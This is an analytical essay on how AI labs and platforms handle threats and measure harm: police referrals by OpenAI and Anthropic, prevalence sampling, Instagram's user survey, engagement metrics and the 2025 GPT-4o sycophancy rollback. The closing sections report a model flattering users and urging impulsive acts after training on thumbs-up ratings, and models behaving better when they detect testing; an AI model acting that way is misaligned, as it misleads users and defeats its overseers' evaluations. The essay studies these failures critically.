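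OpenAI wants the California court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims. It argues that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. According to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026), the province replies that OpenAI made its decision in the United States. Sharma (2026), the province's attorney general, described the messages as "explicit, flagged threats", which goes further than anything OpenAI has confirmed. She says the company has refused to give the province the chats.

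### Referrals since the attack

OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals and that they were helping to disrupt violent plots. It gave no breakdown by country or outcome and no earlier figure for comparison. It also promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but didn't commit to including particular statistics.

As evidence, the company linked to news of an arrest in Brazil. A 36-year-old farmer had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The police held him for 54 days before releasing him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. That puts his arrest around 20 June, so his case can't be one of the referrals from July to September.

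According to Rijo, the man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. This objection is serious whether or not he is guilty. The replies could show that the chatbot set up a fictional story or suggested the violent details, or that it urged him to stop and he carried on.

Two of Anthropic's referrals have also become public, and *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes both. In one, a user in San Francisco told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought a rifle, and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic banned the account and told the police at 9am the following Tuesday. The man said he had been joking, and by early September the police hadn't arrested him.

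About six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office. The next night, she told it she had a new gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, staff read them, and Anthropic reported her. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

Brinsa, a consultant who writes about chatbot failures, complains that Anthropic hasn't published who decides whether to tell the police, how quickly, or by what standard. He doesn't argue that the company should have stayed silent in these two cases. One threat was against Anthropic's own staff and the other against the police, so the cases can't show how readily the company would act on a threat against an ex-wife or a neighbour.

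### Where to set the threshold

The formula for removing a post, p > C / (B + C), also applies to referring a user to the police. Here p is the probability that the user will attack, C is the harm of a mistaken referral, and B is the harm that a correct referral prevents. B is less than the full harm of an attack because the police won't prevent every attack they hear about.

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken referral, and the police can prevent one in five of the attacks reported to them. Then B is 200 and C is 1, and the lab should refer anyone with more than a 1 in 201 chance of attacking, or about 0.5%. Other assumptions give very different thresholds (all of these numbers are invented):

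| | Police prevent 1 in 5 | Police prevent 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| An attack is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken referral | 0.5% | 2% |
| An attack is 100 times as bad | 4.8% | 17% |

All four thresholds are well below 50%, so a lab that waits until it thinks an attack is likely is probably waiting too long. At the lowest threshold, though, the lab would accept up to 200 mistaken referrals for each real attacker. Reviewers also can't reliably tell a 0.5% risk from a 5% risk by reading a chat, especially when attackers are so rare that almost everyone who sounds violent is harmless.

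C is also easy to underestimate. A police visit can frighten or endanger someone in a mental health crisis, particularly if the officers arrive armed and expecting a killer. When other users hear about a mistaken referral, some will stop confiding in chatbots, including people with violent thoughts who might have accepted help. The lab would then lose the warning signs it wanted to act on. No one knows how many people would react this way.

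### Who should decide

Giansante argues in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* that public safety justifies a legal duty to report. Banks must report transactions that may involve money laundering, and health professionals must report some dangerous patients. Neither group sets its own threshold, because failing to report can be catastrophic. Eby wants one minimum threshold for every AI company in Canada, and the Government of British Columbia (2026) has called for national standards. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are those who profit from the technology.

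Banks are only a partial model for labs. A bank's report goes to a specialised agency whose analysts decide whether it deserves an investigation, and NCMEC does similar work for child abuse material. Labs have no equivalent body for threats, so a lab's report may go straight to police officers who have to decide within hours whether to visit someone's home. Canadian officials and OpenAI reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged chats. That would give people outside the company a share in the decision, but it would also mean that more strangers read private conversations.

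Geist argues on civil liberties grounds that a message to a chatbot is hard to distinguish from a search query, a text or an email, and that if the law protects those from proactive monitoring, it should protect chats too. He mainly objects to monitoring, and OpenAI was already monitoring chats in June 2025, though no law required it. Reading the Tumbler Ridge account had already intruded on the user's privacy by the time staff were debating it.

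A legal duty could still change how much companies monitor. If the law punished them for missing a threat, they would have good reason to scan more chats and report every doubtful case. They might prefer to monitor less if it punished them only for failing to report threats they knew about.

Two weeks after the attack, Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged the government to include chatbots in a new version of the lapsed bill. Its successor, Bill C-34, covers chatbots and would require them to be open about their reporting thresholds in a crisis, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. The bill's text, published by the Parliament of Canada, has a more detailed rule for social media. Companies would have to disclose their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, how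 many notifications they made, and which agencies they notified. The words "if any" allow a company to have no criteria, so the rule would not require it to notify the police at all.

Another part of the bill would make chatbots interrupt conversations in which a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that a service would have to scan everyone's chats to find the few that contain such threats, and that people would become wary of discussing history or literature. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association has warned that platforms afraid of fines could suppress lawful speech. In December 2026, the minister responsible said he was open to amendments, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*.

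The argument for dropping a strict test of imminence seems strong, and OpenAI has largely accepted it, since it no longer expects users to reveal a date. The argument for a legal duty to report is weaker while no specialised body exists to receive the reports. Publishing the criteria should be easier to agree on, since Geist also wants companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them.

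### Handling a case

Suppose a classifier flags a user at 4pm on a Friday. He has written for three weeks about hating his former colleagues and has asked about guns, but he has never mentioned a date.

The reviewer needs written criteria that list the facts to look for, such as a named target, access to weapons, past violence and a recent change for the worse. No single fact should be required for a referral. The criteria should also rate seriousness and urgency separately, so that the reviewer follows up on a grave threat with no date in a week instead of closing the file. Banning the user without a referral can be the worst choice, because he is still angry and the lab can no longer see what he writes.

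Next, the reviewer needs help from people who know things that aren't in the text. A clinician may recognise obsessive thoughts that frighten the user, or a psychotic episode that needs a doctor before the police. Someone who knows the region can say which police force to call, whether it can send a mental health team, and whether an apparent plan is actually a joke in local slang. In some countries, a referral could put a political dissident in danger. OpenAI has promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, which should be quicker than going through the FBI and a ministry, as it did in Brazil.

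In some cases, it may be better to alert a family member than the police. OpenAI already alerts parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if it detects signs of acute distress. In April, it announced a similar option that would let adults choose a trusted contact.

One named person should decide whether to tell the police, and that person shouldn't work in public relations or sales. A deputy should cover nights and holidays. Staff who disagree should be able to appeal to a second person, because a reviewer who has read the whole chat may have noticed something that a manager's summary leaves out.

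The decision also needs a deadline, perhaps a few hours if the user might act that night and a few days otherwise. In San Francisco, more than three and a half days passed between the threat and the call to the police. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the delay, but a decision like this shouldn't have to wait until the weekend is over. If the deadline passes without a decision, the case should go automatically to someone more senior.

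Whoever decides should record what they knew, which criteria they applied and who disagreed. With such a record, OpenAI could quickly show a court whether Lehane's team was involved. A lab that refers a user to the police should send the model's replies along with the user's messages, but leave out unrelated conversations. It should later ask the police what they found, to learn which referrals were mistakes.

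A user who is reported to the police by mistake may not be able to point out the error. Bill C-34 would forbid social media companies from mentioning a report to the police when they notify a user of action against a post. Users who don't know about a referral can't appeal it as they could a ban, so a second team should check a sample of referrals.

The same team should review cases that the lab didn't refer. It should reread every case in which any reviewer wanted to call the police, plus a random sample of the rest, without knowing what the first team decided. Each time the lab loosens its criteria, the team should apply the new criteria to recent bans.

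## Measuring harm without misleading yourself

To know whether its users are safer than they were a year ago, a company has to measure how much harm occurs, including harm its staff never noticed. Rechecking its bans and referrals, however carefully, can't tell it this. Facebook and Instagram have published figures on harm for years, and leaked documents show how some of them compare with what Meta's own researchers found.

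### The proactive rate

The proactive rate is the share of the content a company acted on that it found before any user reported it. When Facebook first published this rate for hate speech, it was 23.6%. By 2021 it was over 97%, according to Rosen, the company's vice president of integrity.

In March of that year, however, an internal research team estimated that Facebook's automated systems were removing posts that accounted for only 3–5% of hate speech views, according to Gizmodo Australia. The team estimated that the systems were removing 0.6% of the content that broke the rules on violence and incitement.

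Both figures can be true. Suppose users publish 100,000 posts that break the hate speech rule, and the company removes 4,000 of them. It found 3,880 of those itself and learned of the other 120 from users. The proactive rate is 3,880 / 4,000, or 97%, while 96,000 posts stay up. (This example counts posts, whereas the leaked estimate for hate speech counted views.)

The rate can also rise because a company has made its service worse. In the second column below, the company has hidden the report button, so fewer users manage to report anything.

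| | Easy to report | Hard to report |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Removed after the company found them | 3,880 | 3,880 |
| Removed after a user reported them | 120 | 40 |
| Proactive rate | 97% | 99% |
| Share of rule-breaking posts removed | 4.0% | 3.9% |

Ignoring user reports has the same effect on the proactive rate as hiding the report button. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a proactive rate of 92% for the 159 million scam ads the company removed in 2025. The U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *DLCA v Meta Complaint* (2025) cites an internal estimate from 2023 that users were sending Meta about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them. It alleges that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. The complaint is about messages rather than ads, and it gives only one side of a lawsuit. But a report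 that Meta ignores or wrongly rejects never leads to a removal, so it can't lower the proactive rate.

People also misread the figure. A Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Mark Zuckerberg had told Congress that Facebook removes 94% of the hate speech it finds. The 94% was probably an earlier proactive rate, which doesn't measure the share of detected hate speech that Facebook removes.

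Haugen's lawyers told the US financial regulator that Facebook's statements were false. *Facebook Hides Its Hate Speech Problem*, an essay very critical of the company, argues that the lawyers were wrong. Zuckerberg had said that Facebook took down 12 million pieces of hate speech in Groups, and the essay uses the leaked estimate to calculate that about 250 million probably stayed up. The 12 million figure could be accurate and still mislead anyone who didn't know how much stayed up.

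Rosen conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He argued that counting removals was also the wrong test, because Facebook showed doubtful posts to fewer people without removing them. He preferred prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. The prevalence of hate speech had fallen by almost half in nine months, to about 0.05%, or five views in every 10,000. *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (Davis and Bhattacharyya, November 2021) put it at 0.03%.

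### How to estimate prevalence

Rosen was right that prevalence is the better measure, because it includes posts that nobody found. Facebook (2019) compares it to testing the air for pollution. Staff label a sample of the content people saw to estimate how much of it broke the rules. A post that a million people saw is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post that one person saw. A post that broke the rules counts whether the company missed it, found it too late or wrongly left it up.

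When violations are rare, the sample has to be very large. Suppose a company labels 30,000 views and the true prevalence is 0.05%. It should expect to find about 15 violations, but chance alone could easily make that 8 or 22. The number of labels it needs is roughly:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / h²

Here p is the prevalence and h is the margin of error the company will accept at 95% confidence. If the company wants to measure a prevalence of 0.05% to within a tenth of its value, p is 0.0005 and h is 0.00005, so n is about 768,000. At 30 seconds per label, the labeling would take 6,400 hours.

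Those labels produce one worldwide figure. A country with 1% of the views would contribute about 7,700 of the labels and perhaps four violations, too few to show whether violations there were becoming more or less common. A company that looks only at the worldwide figure could therefore miss a serious problem in a country like Azerbaijan or Honduras.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest gets more information from each label by deliberately sampling more of the posts that a classifier scores as risky. If a post's risk score made it ten times as likely to be sampled, it counts for a tenth as much in the prevalence estimate. The classifier can be wrong without biasing the estimate, as long as every post has some chance of selection. In one simulation, a badly degraded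 classifier widened the margin of error by 63% but hardly changed the estimate.

On three of Pinterest's policies, this method put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample as sampling by views alone. A language model then labels the sample for about a twentieth of what human labeling would cost. Pinterest used to measure prevalence monthly or quarterly and can now measure it daily, using between 10,000 and 100,000 labels for each of the three policies.

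The labels themselves also contain mistakes, and for rare harms the false positives do most of the damage. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1% and the labeller catches every violation but wrongly flags one harmless view in 1,000. It will report a prevalence of about 0.2%, twice the true value. If the true prevalence were 0.05%, the reported figure would be three times too high. A company that knows its labeller's error rates can correct for them:

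true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false positive rate) / (share of violations caught − false positive rate)

People have to check a sample of the labels to find the error rates, and it has to be the same kind of sample that the company uses for the estimate. More labels won't help if the labeller keeps making the same mistake.

Changes in how reviewers label samples have affected Meta's figures. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training. An earlier rise in Facebook's bullying figure had largely the same cause, according to Social Media Today.

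In March 2026, Meta announced that its next reports would also use AI to measure prevalence. The first of these, *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), showed the prevalence of nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, and attributed the fall to language models that had closed gaps in enforcement. That may be right, but the new way of measuring could produce a similar fall alone. Meta could rule this out by labelling one old sample with both methods and publishing both results.

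### What prevalence leaves out

Prevalence measures only content that breaks a company's rules, so it depends on how the company writes them. In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules and began allowing users to accuse people of "mental illness" on the basis of their gender or sexual orientation, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Harmful content surges on Meta platforms after policy rollbacks, report says*. A few months later, Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) described prevalence as largely unchanged for most problem areas. But that measure no longer included the posts Meta had just begun to allow, however many people saw them.

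UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025) suggests the opposite. In the campaign group's survey of 7,000 users, 72% said they were seeing more hate against protected groups. The respondents were mainly women and LGBTQ people, and they were comparing the present with their memory of the past, so the survey can't give a rate for all users. Neither source shows how much hate speech there was by the old definition. Meta could have measured this by continuing to label its samples under that definition for a year.

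Prevalence can also fall while the number of harmful views rises. Suppose a service has 10 billion views a day, of which 0.05%, or 5 million, are of hate speech. A year later, after adding a feed of short videos, it has 20 billion views a day, of which 0.04%, or 8 million, are of hate speech. The company can truthfully announce that prevalence has fallen by a fifth, even though daily views of hate speech have risen by 60%.

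An average also doesn't show who sees the harm. If hate speech makes up 0.05% of post views, someone who looks at 200 posts a day would see it about once every ten days. In practice, many people may see none, while a few get it every day because they are its targets.

Finally, a company can lower prevalence by removing anything that looks slightly suspicious, so it also needs to measure its mistakes. Meta now publishes "enforcement precision", which averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, meaning that roughly one action in eleven or twelve was wrong. In its March report, Meta instead measured mistakes against all content, and reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces users produced in a quarter. If the total were 300 billion, 0.1% would be 300 million pieces. Precision matters more to someone whose post was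 removed, because it measures how often Meta's actions are correct.

Few companies publish even this much. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found public prevalence figures only from Facebook, YouTube and Snap, and described Facebook's exact method as unclear. Pinterest has described its method in detail but keeps the prevalence of sensitive harms confidential.

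Meta paid for an outside audit, and in its *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), the auditor concluded that the figures for the last quarter of 2021 were fairly stated according to specified criteria. An audit like this can catch a wrong calculation, but it doesn't test whether the criteria cover what hurts people.

### Asking users what happened to them

Arturo Bejar ran Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015. He returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram because his teenage daughter and her friends kept getting unwanted sexual advances and harassment there. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he told the US Senate that the company's public figures grossly understated what users experienced.

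He and his colleagues developed the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, or BEEF, and Instagram ran a survey based on it in the summer of 2021. The slides of the results, Instagram (2024), became an exhibit in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. Instagram asked each randomly chosen user about five issues picked at random from a list of 22. One question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?"

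People could answer that the bad experience had happened in the last seven days, earlier, or not at all. Including "earlier" makes the answers about the last week more reliable, because people with an older bad experience would otherwise be tempted to count it as recent.

Accounts of the survey's size differ. CrisisTalk, which interviewed Bejar, reports 237,923 participants, while Tansa reports 270,000 responses. Particle.news' *Meta Presses Key Witness Over Teen Harm Research* describes nearly 238,000 users aged 13 to 15, but this can't be right because the court exhibit includes results for every age group up to 45 and over. If the lower total is correct, about 54,000 people answered a typical question, and only some of them were teenagers.

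The survey's best-known result is that 51.6% of users had at least one bad experience in the previous week. The 22 issues it covered included seeing too many ads, the app crashing, and feeling that not enough people saw one's posts, so the figure isn't the share of users who suffered harm. But Instagram asked each person about only five issues, and the figure would have been higher if it had asked everyone about all 22.

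The answers to single questions are more useful. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 13% reported unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Bejar had first told Zuckerberg that the figure was 24.4%. In *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, Bejar (2023) explains that this figure covered only teenagers who had reported some bad experience, so it was too high for the whole age group. In the exhibit, 54.1% of the age group had reported a bad experience, and 24.4% of 54.1% is 13.2%. Bejar, an experienced safety engineer using numbers from the company's own researchers, had nearly doubled the result by using the wrong denominator.

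In a survey, 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls aged 13 to 15 had been targets of bullying in the past week. A few months later, Davis and Bhattacharyya reported that the prevalence of bullying on Instagram was 0.05–0.06%. The survey figures are more than 140 times as high, but both sets could be accurate because the survey measured the share of people bullied in a week, while prevalence is the share of views that are of bullying content. If a teenager sees 2,000 posts and comments a week (an invented number), a prevalence of 0.055% means that about one of them is bullying.

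They still give very different impressions of how common bullying is, and prevalence also left some bullying out. Instagram counted only cases that a reviewer could recognise without more information, such as a report from the target. Many cases can't be recognised that way. In Bejar's first period at Facebook, half of what teenagers flagged as their most intense bad experiences involved content that looked harmless to outsiders. When Bejar's daughter posted about cars, someone told her to get back to the kitchen. The comment upset her badly, but he thought it was far from breaking any rule.

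Counting reports wouldn't have filled the gap. Bejar told Zuckerberg that 1% of people with a bad experience reported it, and 2% of those got the content taken down, so 10,000 people with bad experiences would produce 100 reports and two removals. Removing content can't fix some problems, such as app crashes, but companies still hear about few bad experiences through reports. Report counts also depend on the form. When Bejar's earlier team redesigned its reporting tool around teenagers' own words, the share of 13- and 14-year-olds who completed it rose from 11% to 82%. A company that counted only reports might have mistaken the effect of the redesign for a surge in bullying.

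### Meta's objections to the survey

Meta's spokesman objected that the survey covered users worldwide and didn't define unwanted advances precisely, according to afridaynews' *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), a repost of a Wall Street Journal article. He also called it absurd to suggest that surveys conflicted with prevalence metrics, saying the company acted on both.

The first point limits what anyone can say about American teenagers in particular, but harm to a 14-year-old in another country matters just as much. The lack of a definition is a weakness, since one person might count a clumsy compliment and another only an explicit picture. It matters less here than it would for, say, terrorist propaganda, because only the recipient can say whether a message was unwanted. Non-response may be a bigger problem. Instagram knew the ages of only the 67.5% of respondents who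 finished the survey, and having just had a bad week may have made people more or less likely to finish.

The claim that there was no conflict is harder to accept. According to afridaynews, Bejar argued that the gap between the two sets of numbers suggested Meta's definitions were wrong. When promotions depend on a metric, the people best placed to question it have a reason not to. The article describes managers who had built careers on small improvements in prevalence and weren't receptive to the idea that the approach wasn't working.

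Meta's lawyers challenged this survey's credibility at a trial in New Mexico. That trial and an earlier one in Los Angeles, where Bejar also testified, ended in verdicts against Meta, according to Jewish World Review. Those verdicts were about the company's conduct and don't validate the survey's percentages. At another trial in August 2026, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified that it was "news to me" that employees had limited his exposure to data on teen safety (Bell, 2026, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*).

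A company can remove much of the uncertainty about single percentages by asking the same questions repeatedly and tracking the change, because about the same proportion of people will probably misunderstand a question each time. Bejar's team intended to run the survey every six months.

Instagram also included a comparison group, whose version of the app lacked the safety team's recent changes. Users with the changes reported seeing fewer disturbing images and having less trouble posting, but they worried more about their data. That comparison is better evidence of whether the team's work helped than any trend, because both groups experienced the same news and school holidays.

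### The figures labs publish

AI labs and outside testers often report how a model does on a fixed set of dangerous requests, using measures such as the refusal rate (the share of requests the model declines) and the jailbreak rate (the share of attempts to get around its training and filters that succeed). These tests are good for comparing models under the same conditions, but they don't measure harm in the world.

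Suppose a model refuses 98% of test requests one year and its successor refuses 99% the next, while dangerous requests from real users grow from 10,000 to 30,000. If real requests resemble the test, dangerous answers rise from 200 to 300. Real requests may also differ from the test, because attackers drop methods that have stopped working, while a fixed test keeps measuring them. Some models also behave better when they detect that they are being tested. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so labs should also report how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

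Another problem with jailbreak rates is that attackers can try again. If 2% of attempts succeed and an attacker makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 64%. If a lab halves the rate to 1% but new software lets the attacker make 500 attempts, the chance rises to over 99%. Publishing how much time and money a competent attacker needs to succeed would be more informative.

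Neither a rise nor a fall in the number of banned accounts is clearly an improvement. Anthropic's total rose almost eightfold from one half-year to the next. More bans could mean better detection, more abuse, a lower threshold for banning, or the same spammers opening ten times as many accounts. If the total fell next year, Anthropic might have deterred abusers, or they might have learned to avoid its classifiers.

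OpenAI's count of police referrals has a similar defect, because the company published it without an earlier figure for comparison or, as Rijo points out, the number of users or conversations behind it. Suppose a lab refers 200 of 400 users who are planning violence in one quarter, and 300 of 1,000 a year later. It can announce a 50% rise in referrals even though the number of such users it missed has grown from 200 to 700. OpenAI also hasn't committed to particular statistics for its safety reports, so it could choose which figures to publish after seeing them.

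A lab could measure the prevalence of misuse much as Pinterest does. It would draw conversations at random, including those that no classifier had flagged, remove names, have a model label them, and have people check some of the labels. This would work for fairly common problems, such as scams or bad advice to people in distress, but not for the rarest ones. If one conversation in a million involved planning an attack, the formula above would require 384 million labels, and even Pinterest's method would need tens of millions. For such harms, the lab could plant realistic test conversations without telling its reviewers and count how many its systems catch.

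Prevalence also means something different for a chatbot. On a social network, much of the harm happens when someone sees the post, so counting views makes sense. But if a gang uses a chatbot to write a fake job advertisement, that counts as one conversation whether the gang sends the advertisement to ten people or a million.

Surveys have a similar gap. A lab should ask its users whether the chatbot gave them frightening or harmful answers. But the victims of a fake job offer may never have used the chatbot, and may not know that one wrote the offer.

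### A checklist for a safety figure

Suppose a lab wants to publish a figure for fake job offers written with its model. It should have these five things:

- A denominator. "We banned 340 accounts" can't show whether the problem is growing, but "12 conversations per million" can. The lab should publish the total number of conversations too, so that readers can tell when the rate has fallen only because harmless use has grown.
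- An independent sample. Someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the result should draw it from all conversations, not just the flagged ones, and people should check the labels.
- A user-reported measure. Here the lab should ask job seekers, perhaps through a job site, whether they have received a fake offer in the last seven days. It should repeat the same question every six months.
- A measure of wrongful action, such as the share of refusals and bans that hit honest recruiters. The lab should divide its mistakes by the number of actions it took, since dividing by all conversations will make almost any error rate look tiny.
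- A definition fixed in advance. The lab should write down what counts as a fake job offer before it sees any results. If it later changes the definition or the labelling model, it should label one sample both ways and publish both numbers.

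## Giving safety staff a say in product launches

A good estimate of harm makes little difference if the people who decide on a launch look only at growth. Product teams usually judge a change with an A/B test, in which one random group of users gets the new version and another keeps the old one. The company then compares the two groups, often on engagement metrics, which measure how much people use the product, such as daily users, comments or thumbs-up ratings.

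Engagement metrics are quick to collect. People tend to return to products that help them, but they also comment and share when they are angry, confused or worried. A fake job offer that promises triple the usual wage may get more comments than a real one, because some readers ask whether it's genuine and others call it a scam. A network that ranks posts by comments will show the fake offer to more people, even though nobody at the company wanted that.

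### Facebook's points for "meaningful" interactions

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg gave Facebook's product managers the new goal of getting people to interact more with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, describes a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

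The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and calculated it in points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, strangers or members of the same group. Facebook had some basis for its weights, since KEYT reports that the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who they interacted with than about the type of interaction.

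But a comment earned the same points whether it was kind or hostile. Suppose a photo of a repaired bicycle gets 200 likes and ten friendly comments, while a post insulting cyclists gets 20 likes and 40 furious comments. Without the multipliers, the photo earns 500 points and the insult earns 1,220.

Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about this in autumn 2018. One of its posts, about things white people say, had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and articles about animals had trouble reaching people.

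Facebook's researchers similarly found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. One Polish party estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain reported that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

Some of this evidence is weak. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and wanted Facebook to change course, and a political party that runs nasty posts would rather blame an algorithm than itself. However, Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and many users it surveyed in summer 2018 thought their feeds had got worse. Meanwhile, the figures the company watched most closely looked good. Comments fell more slowly, and the number of daily users mostly improved.

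In April 2019, a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who aren't friends or followers of the original poster. The integrity team later focused on "downstream MSI", a part of the formula that promoted a post if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or reshare it. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020, and was already making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

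Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to go further. She wrote in an April 2020 memo that he was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

That condition made effective fixes hard to approve. MSI included angry comments and reshares of false posts, so preventing them would lower the metric. In effect, Facebook had protected growth by setting a limit that no safety experiment could breach.

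Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that people will exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had an integrity team to find and reduce such problems. A spokesman added that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Both points are reasonable, but neither explains why the company turned down a fix from the team it had hired for this purpose. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom said the downsides of engagement metrics for sensitive topics had outweighed the benefits.

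A later study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues, 2025), compared Twitter's engagement ranking with what users said they wanted. Users answered questions about tweets the algorithm had picked for them and about the newest tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm showed them more anger and more hostility towards the other political side, and they didn't prefer the political tweets it had picked. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced the hostility, but may also have shown people more views they already held. Asking users what they want is therefore an improvement on counting their comments, despite this possible side effect.

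### A chatbot that flattered its users

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the April update. During training, the company scores the model's answers on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and the model becomes more likely to give high-scoring answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

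A small change in weights can be enough. Suppose a user asks whether to spend their savings on a doubtful business idea, and the model could give an honest answer or a flattering one (all scores are invented):

| | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

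In this example, training favours flattery as soon as the thumbs signal counts for more than a third of the total.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Although OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, the company had no launch test for it. OpenAI launched the update because of users' positive signals, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

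The A/B tests were a poor way to check whether the testers' doubts were justified. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and also counted those ratings in the tests, so a model that had learned to flatter users would score well in training and in the tests.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

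For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users of a new version of ChatGPT, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back every day. The Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, thought HH praised users too much and did too much to keep conversations going.

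The two accounts differ on whether staff had explicitly identified sycophancy as a concern. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the experts had identified the problem by name, and managers had more evidence than a vague feeling.

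The version that OpenAI restored, GG, was sycophantic too. Altman acknowledged at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. But GG was better than its predecessor at maths, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would block a launch on testers' judgement even when A/B test results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early.

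The pressure for growth continued. GPT-5, released that August, flattered people less and did more to challenge delusions, but some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The goals in an accompanying memo included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

OpenAI says it wants "healthy engagement", and that people who return must find ChatGPT useful. Many do, but when OpenAI and MIT studied 981 people over a month, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study shows that a high return rate is no evidence that users are well, though it doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may simply use ChatGPT more.

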